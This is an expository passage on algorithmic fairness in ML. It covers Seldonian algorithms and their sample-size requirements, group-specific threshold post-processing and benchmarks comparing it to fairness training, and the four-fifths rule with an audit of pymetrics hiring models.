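The measured gap is 0.072, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.10 would pass although the true gap is 0.12. Even with a million applicants, the measured gap would stay close to 0.072. If the lender asked a sample of applicants for their actual group and found that 80% of its guesses about group were right, it could divide 0.072 by 0.6 and recover 0.12. This correction would also make the margin of error at least 1.67 times as large.

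Guesses can also exaggerate a gap if they depend on features that affect the decision. Suppose half of B lives in neighbourhoods where most people belong to B, and the lender approves 26% of these applicants but 50% of the rest of B. A guess based on neighbourhood would assign only the applicants from those neighbourhoods to B. The measured gap would be 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24, twice the true gap.

Lin and Booth estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group instead of guessing a single group, which preserves some of the uncertainty. Their method needs no recorded examples of group membership because it looks for clusters of people with similar features, but those clusters may not match the racial or other groups that matter.

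### Algorithms that can decline to return a model

A significance test lets a model pass unless the data shows a problem. In 2019, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, reversed this default with Seldonian algorithms, which return a model only if the data gives strong evidence that it meets the fairness limit.

Let g be the fairness gap minus the tolerance, so that g ≤ 0 means the model is within the limit. If D is the data and a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it, the requirement is

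Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the datasets the algorithm could have received may lead it to return a model that breaks the limit. This does not mean that the model treats 95% of people fairly, because the probability is over possible datasets, not people.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The user chooses a fairness measure, a tolerance and δ. In one version, the user can type a formula, such as a limit of 0.1 on the difference between men's and women's false negative rates.
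2. The program divides the data into two parts.
3. In candidate selection, it uses the first part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass the coming test. If it expects a margin of error of 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.05, it looks for a model with a gap of at most 0.01.
4. In the safety test, it uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the gap. If the bound is within the tolerance, it returns the model. Otherwise, it returns the answer "no solution found".

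As with choosing a penalty weight, the final check needs separate data. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, a guide to software for building these algorithms, suggests trying different training settings when the program finds no solution. But if a developer repeats the safety test on the same data after each change, an unfair model has another chance to pass each time, and the 5% limit no longer holds. The developer should judge new settings using only the first part of the data, or collect new data for another test.

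The safety test does not depend on how the candidate model was trained. A developer could apply it to a model trained with a fixed penalty or a Lagrange multiplier, as long as the test data was not used in training.

### How many people a guarantee takes

The strictest version of the safety test uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average is more than t above the measured average is at most

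e^(−2nt²).

The same limit applies to the chance that the true average is more than t below the sample average. The inequality holds for any sample size and any distribution of outcomes.

Suppose a lender wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the selection rate in A is at most 0.05 higher than in B. Even if the measured rates are equal, the true rate in A could be higher and the true rate in B lower. The lender can allow an error of 0.025 in each rate and a 2.5% risk of exceeding it. Setting e^(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 gives

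n = ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 2,950 people per group.

Less cautious calculations need fewer people. The table assumes that the measured gap is zero.

| Method | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality for each rate separately | 2,950 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for the gap as a whole | 1,200 |
| Normal approximation, with rates near one half | 540 |

Methods such as Student's t-test, which is close to the normal approximation for large groups, are only approximately valid. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on them "quasi-Seldonian". These algorithms are more practical but risky for very small groups, such as the two girls, whose interval was misleadingly narrow.

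The required sample size rises quickly under realistic conditions. If the measured gap is 0.02, only 0.03 of the tolerance remains for error, and the separate Hoeffding bounds require about 8,200 people per group. If the limit applies to true positive rates, the bounds require 2,950 repayers in each group, or about 9,800 applicants in B. These figures cover only the safety test, which uses 60% of the data in the lending example in *Tutorial D*. The other 40% is used to choose the model.

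The number of people needed in each subgroup grows slowly as the number of protected subgroups increases. With ten subgroups and a total risk of 5%, the limit on each subgroup's gap can have only a 0.5% risk of failing, which raises the number needed from 2,950 to about 4,800.

A significance test can therefore easily miss a disparity in a group of 50, while a Seldonian algorithm with a limit covering that group can reject every model and return "no solution found". This protects the group's members from an unproven model, but the lender must still decide what to do next. It may continue with its old procedure, which may never have been tested.

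### Predicting grades in Brazil

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. As in their 2017 paper, the fairness measure was the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women.

Three ordinary methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The team's summary, UMass' *AI Safety*, puts the difference at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. A university that used these predictions to choose students would have underestimated the women. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the difference within a tolerance of 0.05, with δ = 0.05, and always found a solution.

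In a second experiment, the models predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0. Thomas and colleagues tested five fairness definitions: demographic parity, a limit on the ratio of selection rates, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal false positive rates. They repeated the experiment 250 times with different amounts of data.

Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five limits, and with a reasonable amount of data they did so without a significant loss of accuracy. The two other methods, Fairlearn (which is based on the reductions approach) and the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, each exceeded the limit for at least one definition of fairness. UMass describes some of the results as "wildly unfair".

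Part of the difference arises because a Seldonian algorithm could decline to return a model without this counting as a failure, while the rivals always returned one. An algorithm that always answered "no solution found" would have a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate is informative only alongside the share of runs that produced a model. The rivals were also not designed for every fairness definition in the test, and *Tutorial D* acknowledges that Fairlearn's definitions do not exactly match its own. The experiment is good evidence that a safety test prevents violations, but weaker evidence that Seldonian training finds better models than its rivals do.

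### When new people differ from the data

The guarantee assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a strong credit record. In its test data, 50% of group A and 48% of group B have strong records. If the data covers enough people, the 0.02 gap in approval rates passes a test with a tolerance of 0.05. The lender then advertises in a new region, and only 38% of its new applicants from B have strong records. The gap rises to 0.12, although the model and its certificate have not changed. A deployed hiring system had a similar problem when its applicants differed from its test data.

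Experiments that resample existing data cannot detect this problem. Seldonian ML estimates how often its lending models break the limit by drawing new datasets from the same 1,000 people and treating those people as the whole population, so the result shows how the method performs when the assumption holds. A lender has to keep measuring the gap among new applicants to find out whether the assumption still holds.

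The guarantee also covers only the measure the user chose. A limit on approval rates does not cover what happens to borrowers afterwards. That would need a guarantee based on data about those outcomes.

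## Adjusting decisions after training, and how the methods compare

A lender that buys its credit scores from another company cannot add a penalty or a constraint to the training, but it can change how it turns the scores into decisions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Researchers call this post-processing. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds this way with the lowest expected loss.

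### Two curves and the region they share

Suppose the lender's scores are less informative about group B than in the original example. As before, 500 of the 1,000 applicants in A would repay, as would 300 of the 1,000 in B. Three possible thresholds give these rates.

| Threshold | True positive rate in A | False positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
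| 0.7 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The curve runs from 0% on both rates, where the lender refuses everyone, to 100% on both, where the lender approves everyone. More informative scores produce a higher curve. In this example, B's curve is never above A's.

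The lender can also make some decisions at random, which lets it reach any point between a curve and the diagonal, where repayers and non-repayers have the same chance of approval. For example, if it tosses a coin to choose between two thresholds, a group's rates fall halfway between the rates at those thresholds.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the point has to lie under both curves. Equal opportunity requires only the same true positive rate, which the lender can achieve with a separate threshold for each group and no randomness.

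With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the true positive rates are 80% in A and 60% in B. Raising A's threshold to 0.7 equalises them with the fewest wrong decisions. For equalized odds, the best pair of rates that both groups can reach is B's current true positive rate of 60% and false positive rate of 15%. The lender can give A the same rates by keeping the threshold at 0.5 and cancelling a quarter of A's approvals at random, which cuts A's true positive rate from 80% to 60% and its false positive rate from 20% to 15%.

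| Rule | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) | Wrong decisions out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 80%, 60% | 20%, 15% | 425 |
| Equal opportunity: 0.7 in A, 0.5 in B | 60%, 60% | 10%, 15% | 475 |
| Equalized odds: 0.5 in both, with a quarter of A's approvals cancelled | 60%, 60% | 15%, 15% | 500 |

Equalized odds makes the lender issue 25 more bad loans in A than equal opportunity does, and no more good ones. Neither rule helps anyone in B. The lender could help B by lowering B's threshold to 0.2, which would raise B's true positive rate to 80% but bring the number of wrong decisions to 540.

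The same approach works if the lender receives only the model's yes-or-no decisions. For each group, the lender then chooses the probability of approving someone the model approved and the probability of approving someone the model refused. Finding the best four probabilities is a small linear program. Here, the solution is to approve people the model approved with probability 0.75 in group A and 1 in group B, and to approve no one the model refused.

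*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that post-processing for equalized odds leaves every group with performance no better than the weakest group's, and often worse. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender now loses money by predicting badly for B and so has a reason to collect better information about B. But 100 people in A who would have repaid also no longer get loans.

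### Treating equal scores differently

To set the thresholds, the lender needs past applicants' scores, groups and labels. To apply them, it needs each new applicant's group.

Using different thresholds for different groups raises a moral objection, apart from the US ban on using race or sex in lending decisions. With thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the lender refuses an applicant from A who scores 0.6 and approves one from B with the same score. If the scores are calibrated within groups, both applicants have a 60% chance of repaying. The threshold that costs the lender least depends only on the costs of its two kinds of mistake, so with calibrated scores it is the same for every group. Different thresholds then reflect the fairness rule, not a difference in risk. Someone who believes past discrimination distorted the labels could reply that equal scores don't show equal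 merit. But this reply also weakens the case for equalized odds, which relies on the same labels.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, describe a version that does not need the applicant's group. It uses the probability that the applicant belongs to each group, estimated from other features. For demographic parity, approving someone counts towards a group's advantage by

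(probability of belonging to the group ÷ the group's share of applicants) − 1.

A lender can calculate B's selection rate minus the overall rate by averaging one number per applicant. If B makes up half of all applicants, approving someone who is 80% likely to belong to B counts as 0.6, approving someone who is 20% likely counts as −0.6, and refusing anyone counts as zero. A lender that wants to help B therefore favors applicants who seem likely to belong to it. This avoids recording anyone's race, but US lending law probably forbids it too, as a deliberate use of proxies.

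Reject-option relabelling is a cruder way to treat groups differently. When scores are close to the threshold, it approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the other group. If these scores run from 0.4 to 0.6, this amounts to a threshold of 0.4 for the disadvantaged group and 0.6 for the other. The method changes decisions only in these uncertain cases, but somebody has to specify which group is disadvantaged.

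### A benchmark of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested many researchers' assumption that such a simple adjustment must be worse than building fairness into training. They used 11,000 models on 11 tasks. Ten tasks used US census data on income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house, with either two or four racial groups. The other used a survey of medical care.

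For each task, they trained 1,000 models of four standard types, either in the ordinary way or with one of five fairness methods. Two of these methods change the data before training, and three act during training, including the reductions approach and its grid-search version. They tried 50 random choices of settings for each combination of model type and training method, so the rival methods had many chances to do well.

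Earlier comparisons had two flaws, according to Cruz and Hardt. One was that researchers usually required post-processing to achieve exact equality but allowed other methods a small gap. In the lending example, exact equalized odds requires random cancellations and results in 500 wrong decisions. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender can use the equal-opportunity thresholds, which leave a gap of only five percentage points in false positive rates, and make at most 475 wrong decisions. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any tolerance.

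The other flaw was that the methods started from models of different quality. Suppose an ordinary model is right 79% of the time with a gap of 0.20, and a fairness-trained model is right 74% of the time with a gap of 0.05. The second is fairer but less accurate, so neither is clearly better. Cruz and Hardt solve this with what they call unprocessing, choosing new group-specific thresholds for the fairness-trained model that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. If this raises its accuracy only to 77%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Post-processing the ordinary model to a gap of 0.05 should then give at least as good a result as the fairness-trained model.

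They unprocessed all 1,000 models for each task and selected the most accurate one, using data not used in training. They then post-processed that model to a range of tolerances in steps of 0.01 and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on new people. On every task, at every level of unfairness, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

The theory explains why this could happen. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, adjusting them is close to the best way to satisfy equalized odds. Modern methods predict well from large tables of data, so there may be little left for fairness training to improve. Adjustment also takes little computing time. Finding the thresholds usually took seconds once the scores were available, while training with the reductions approach took at least ten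 times as long as ordinary training.

The result is strong evidence for a fairly narrow claim about equalized odds on large tables of data, not images or text. The margins of error on the smaller medical dataset were wide, and other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which post-processing does badly. The benchmark also left out many methods that had no usable public software. Hardt helped invent the winning method, although the code and detailed results are public.

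Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computation these methods use may have produced better scores. A developer who wants the best result should therefore consider models trained with and without fairness methods, then adjust whichever has the best scores. A US lender cannot make that adjustment, so for lending the benchmark mostly shows how much the ban on using race may reduce accuracy.

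### Noisy data and small groups

Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared methods on differentially private synthetic data. Such data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones, with enough random noise that no single person's record has much effect on the result. They trained three types of model on private versions of four datasets, three real and one simulated, and tested the models on original records kept out of training. They repeated the whole process 20 times.

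Reject-option relabelling and equalized-odds adjustment gave the best results on a score that combines predictive performance with the gap in selection rates or true positive rates. In 73% of comparisons, the better of these two beat the best method that changes the training data, and in 79% it beat the best method that acts during training. One likely reason is that post-processing adjusts predictions directly, while the other methods have to learn from noisy records.

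Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned post-processing on original records in the main test, which gave it an advantage, but the ranking stayed the same when they tuned it on private records. The study supports Cruz and Hardt's conclusion under harder conditions, though only for two groups at a time and a few established methods. Success also depended on the measure. Across all the fairness methods, the average gap between groups fell by 0.12 for true positive rates and by 0.09 for selection rates, but grew by 0.02 for overall accuracy.

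The results in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* look less favourable at first. The paper, by an independent researcher, applied group-specific thresholds to models for purposes ranging from criminal justice to farm lending. Thresholds meant to equalise selection rates narrowed the gap for only 9 of the 14 models that started with a gap above 0.20, and widened it for three of the four that started below 0.05.

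Most of the failures at high gaps came from how the study measured the gaps. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the largest gap between groups depended on these eight people. Among groups of at least 30 people, the thresholds narrowed the gap for 13 of the 14 models. The exception was a random forest, a type of model that can almost memorise its training data. Its gap rose from 0.24 to 0.36 with thresholds chosen on the training data, but fell to less than 0.01 with thresholds chosen on separate data.

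The evidence that adjustment harms nearly fair models is weak. Of the three gaps that widened, one went from 0.018 to 0.019, and the other two came from the same farm-loan data. The study's more useful lesson is to choose thresholds using people who were not in the training data and to check every group's size.

It also shows how misleading a ratio can be. One credit model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual rate. The fairness condition may not be the only cause, because the software also switched to a goal that gives defaulters and repayers equal total weight.

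### The price of several definitions at once

The same curves can help a developer satisfy several definitions approximately. Demographic parity and equalized odds put linear limits on each group's true and false positive rates. Predictive parity is harder to handle because precision is a ratio of two quantities that both change. Jiang and Dobriban therefore fix a target precision, solve the problem, and repeat for many targets.

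By Chouldechova's equation, a target of 0.8 requires a false positive rate 0.25 times the true positive rate in group A and about 0.11 times in group B. Each relationship plots as a straight line through the origin, so a linear program can find the best point for each group near its line and under its curve.

With a limit of 0.05 on the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision, accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on the COMPAS data and from 79% to 69% on census income data. The average gap in precision was still 0.07 on both datasets, above the limit. A rule chosen with knowledge of the test outcomes was only 62% accurate on COMPAS and 69% on the census data, so the fairness definitions, rather than the method, caused most of the loss.

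Some of the disparity also moved to a quantity the constraints did not cover, the share of people with a negative decision who actually had a positive label. In lending, these people would be refused applicants who would have repaid. The gap between groups in this share grew from 0.03 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.08 to 0.23 on the census data. When Jiang and Dobriban limited this gap and the gaps in precision and true positive rate to 0.10 each on the census data, accuracy was only 57% and selection rates differed by 48 percentage points.

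Satisfying a single definition of fairness reduced accuracy much less. Another post-processing method that aimed only at demographic parity kept 78% accuracy on the census data, although it widened the gap in precision from 0.23 to 0.35.

### A college that cannot open its model

Post-processing is often the only option for an organisation that buys its predictions. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation at a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses software to predict which new students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact those who seem at risk. The team could not experiment on the college's system, so they trained a similar model on the college's records and treated that model as closed. They had records of 168,550 students and tested six adjustment methods on 42,138 of them.

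Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. The team's version of reject-option relabelling was meant to reduce such gaps, but it treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged. It therefore raised their predicted success rate to 92.1% and lowered the rate for domestic students to 71.3%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to nearly 21.

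A second method made the same assumption. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 95.6%. This could harm students, because advisers do not call those who are predicted to succeed. Among international students who did not complete their programmes, the share predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%.

McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate. Reject-option relabelling now cut the gap to 8.6 points, but it also hid more struggling domestic students from advisers. The second method changed nothing, because its other rules could not correct predictions for a majority.

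The gap may not have needed closing. The error rates in the study imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students completed their programmes, a difference of about 19 points. The gap in the unadjusted model's predictions was therefore slightly smaller than the real one. It is also odd to treat a prediction of success as a benefit when the system is meant to find people who need help.

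Other methods reached their targets in ways the college could not use. One set a separate threshold for each group so that it predicted success for about half of every group. Advisers would then have to contact roughly half of all students. Another had to keep the true positive rates for different genders within 0.05 of each other. The rates for women and men were already 97% and 93%, but the rate for the few students whose gender was recorded as unknown was only 67%. The method raised all three above 99% by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who did not complete their programmes, it predicted success for 84% of the women, up from 56%, and 73% of the men, up from 41%.

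McConvey and colleagues call an adjustment "fairness theatre" when it improves the reported numbers while students' experience stays the same or gets worse. Their exact figures may not apply elsewhere, since they come from one college, a substitute model and the team's own versions of published methods. But the mistake about group size is easy to make and hard for a buyer to notice. A buyer can guard against it by stating which group an adjustment should help and checking both kinds of error in every group before and after the adjustment.

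### Choosing where to intervene

Group-specific thresholds are a sensible first choice for achieving equalized odds when the scores are good and the law allows the decision-maker to use group membership. If the law forbids this, the developer usually has to change the data or the training instead. In both cases, a safety test on separate data can check the finished decisions.

| Type of method | Access it needs | What it can promise | How it usually fails |
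|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the training data | The data, people's groups and the ability to retrain | A weaker link between group and label or features in the data, but no limit on the gap in decisions | It leaves much of the gap or costs a lot of accuracy |
| Fairness penalty | The training program and people's groups in the training data | A price on measured unfairness, but no particular limit | The surrogate improves while the actual gap stays large |
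| Hard fairness constraint | The same as for a penalty | For some methods, nearly the lowest error within a stated tolerance on the training data | The gap is larger for new people, or the model treats everyone the same |
| Group-specific thresholds | Scores, labels for past cases and each new person's group | The best error-rate equality those scores allow, on the data that set the thresholds | The law forbids it, small groups distort the thresholds, or one group simply gets worse decisions |
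| Reject-option relabelling | Scores, each new person's group and a decision about who is disadvantaged | Changes only to cases near the threshold | It favours the wrong group or has too few borderline cases to work with |
| Safety test on separate data | Decisions, groups and any labels the definition needs, for people outside the training data | A limit on the chance of accepting a model that exceeds the tolerance | It finds no acceptable model for small groups, or the population changes afterwards |

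## The four-fifths rule in hiring: a constraint tested in use

Any method of limiting unfairness requires someone to choose how large a gap between groups to tolerate. A company can base this tolerance on cost, by deciding how much it would pay to close each point of the gap, or on the smallest gap it could reliably detect. Many developers instead borrow a number from US employment law. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure is suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest selection rate.

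The hiring-software company pymetrics trained its models to avoid such gaps. Independent researchers later examined about four million of the models' recommendations, a more thorough test in use than most fairness constraints have had.

### The ratio and the significance test

The four-fifths rule sets a minimum of 0.8 for the impact ratio. If an employer selects 50% of the most favoured group, it has to select at least 40% of every other group. If it selects only 5% of the most favoured group, 4% of the others is enough.

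In a small group, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) therefore follow the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and also require a statistically significant gap. Let a and b be the selection rates of two groups with n and m members, and let p be the selection rate of the two groups combined. The test calculates

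z = (a − b) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)].

A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. Adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

| People in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.2 | No, because the gap could be due to chance |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 7.1 | No, because the ratio is above 0.8 |

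In the last row, the employer passes the four-fifths rule even though it selects 500 fewer people from the second group than it would at equal rates, a difference that chance cannot explain.

### The rule's place in a legal case

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, both of which apply to employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification.

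The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII covered the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

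Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
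3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio below 0.8 matters only at the first step. A haulage company that hires only licensed lorry drivers might have a ratio of 0.6 for women, but it could easily justify requiring the licence.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for even the first step of a disparate impact case. Courts give more weight to significance tests because these tests produce more consistent results. The four-fifths rule is mainly a tool for regulators with limited resources.

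Calculating any statistic also requires choosing whom to compare. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, someone suspects that New York discriminates against women when hiring firefighters for Brooklyn. The right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and courts decide case by case.

### A rule of thumb turned into software

Watkins and colleagues mainly object that computer scientists call a simple ratio of selection rates "disparate impact" and have built it into popular fairness software. A developer whose model scores above 0.8 might conclude that it is lawful, although the software does not test for significance, justification or alternatives.

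The software version also differs from the original rule. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, while the usual formula divides the minority's selection rate by the majority's. Suppose an employer selects 40% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants. The formula gives 1.5, which passes, but under the guidelines the majority has an impact ratio of 0.67, which fails.

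The formula also allows only two groups, so a developer has to merge all minority groups into one, which can hide a low selection rate in one of them.

This criticism removes most of the reason for choosing 0.8 outside hiring, though it doesn't make the number a bad engineering target. The agencies that adopted it wanted a practical way to spot procedures worth investigating, not a definition of acceptable inequality. A hospital that applies the same limit to a cancer-screening programme needs its own reason to accept a selection rate that is a fifth lower for one group than for another.

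### Games, models and recommendations

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. To build a model, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job and trains the model to distinguish them from random people in its database. The label therefore records whether someone resembles current employees, not whether they would do the job well.

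The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, about 42% of applications score too low to be recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejected because the average position attracts about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

Pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that it had constrained each one during training to avoid adverse impact. The company's own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law.

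Bommasani and colleagues then obtained data on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research. The pooled selection rates again satisfied the four-fifths rule, but the results for individual positions were very different.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
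|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The last column covers only positions with enough data on race, which for Black applicants meant 772 of the 1,746. It also includes a correction for testing many positions at once. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded at this stage, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 14.7% of applications, and equal rates would have meant 29,320 more recommendations.

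Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected, and their totals are almost certainly too low. The percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who report their race may differ from those who do not.

The results also do not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. Employers could combine a recommendation with other information, so the final hiring gaps may have been larger or smaller than the gaps in the recommendations.

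### How pooling hides gaps

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table below adds numbers to this example.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
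| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75, against white applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60, against Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1 |

For each job, the groups' selection rates differ significantly and fail the four-fifths rule, but the rates are equal when the two jobs are pooled. The software's favourable treatment of warehouse applicants does not help people rejected for the finance job.

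Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the software recommends 80% of applicants to the warehouse and 40% of applicants to the finance firm, regardless of race. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose the warehouse and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose finance, the pooled rates are 72% and 48%. The ratio is 0.67, although both groups have the same rate within each job.

The pooled figures in the pymetrics data passed partly because pooling diluted the 29-point shortfall. It affected about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, so it averages 7.4 points over all of them. The pooled gap between Black and white applicants was even smaller, at 5.8 points, so something else must have narrowed it, such as small gaps in Black applicants' favour elsewhere or a tendency for Black applicants to choose positions where more people were recommended. This comparison is only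 approximate, because the most selected group in a position was not always white. Large gaps in opposite directions were not the main reason the pooled figures passed, since very few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants.

Even pooling similar jobs hid adverse impact in individual positions. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, the impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Among computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but one position in six showed adverse impact against them.

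Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should test each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply to individual jobs. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring algorithms, may encourage auditors to combine positions instead. The city's guidance describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge all the data.

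Separate tests also have a weakness, because many positions have few applicants from some groups. If a model recommends 18 of 30 white applicants, the gap becomes statistically significant only when it recommends 10 or fewer of 30 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.56. When groups are small, a nonsignificant result should be treated as unresolved rather than as a pass.

Neither kind of audit would detect people whom every employer rejects, because the four-fifths rule compares groups within a single position. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, pymetrics' models rejected 4% all ten times, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. One cause is that applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days, so different employers often judge the same results. In 42 cases, companies even shared a model.

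### Why the constraint did not hold

Pooling explains why Bommasani and colleagues found a problem that pymetrics' researchers did not, but not why the problem existed. The company tried to remove bias from each model separately, so a model that met its constraint in use should have passed the test for its own position.

Random variation in the 2018–2022 data is also a poor explanation. The correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, or about four of the 82 positions flagged for Black applicants.

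However, random variation could have misled pymetrics when it checked its models before release. Suppose a model would recommend 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the company checked it on 100 people from each group, the measured ratio would be at least 0.8 about one time in three. Training a model to meet the limit exactly increases this risk, because a small error in the estimate can then hide a violation. The study did not test whether pymetrics checked too few people.

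Another possibility is that the applicants differed from the people on whom pymetrics trained and checked its models. A constraint that holds for a general database may fail for people who apply to one bank in one city. To test this, researchers could run every model on the same large group of people. If the gaps disappeared, differences between applicants would be the likely cause. Bommasani and colleagues ran 495 models on a random sample of 939 applicants to study repeated rejection, but a sample of that size would include only about 34 people known to be Black, too few to measure most racial gaps.

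The funded audit could not have settled the matter either, because it examined how pymetrics trained seven models, not what happened to applicants. Even an audit of real outcomes for seven randomly chosen positions would have found no adverse impact nearly half the time if 10.6% of all positions had it.

The data therefore strongly support pooling as the reason the gaps went unnoticed, but they do not show what caused the gaps. Whatever the cause, a company that uses a similar constraint has to check each position again once real people have applied.

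### Correcting a gap or treating people alike

An employer that finds a gap may face legal risk whether or not it acts. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

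Methods for enforcing a fairness constraint differ in how openly they use race. Group-specific thresholds are the clearest case of disparate treatment, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. A constraint applied during training is harder to classify, because the finished model gives the same score to any two people with the same game results, but the developer considered race when choosing the model.

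The Office of Legal Counsel argues in its opinion that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts accepted this, a constraint like the one pymetrics used might itself be unlawful. The Office also argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers towards racial quotas, because almost every hiring practice affects some group more than others.

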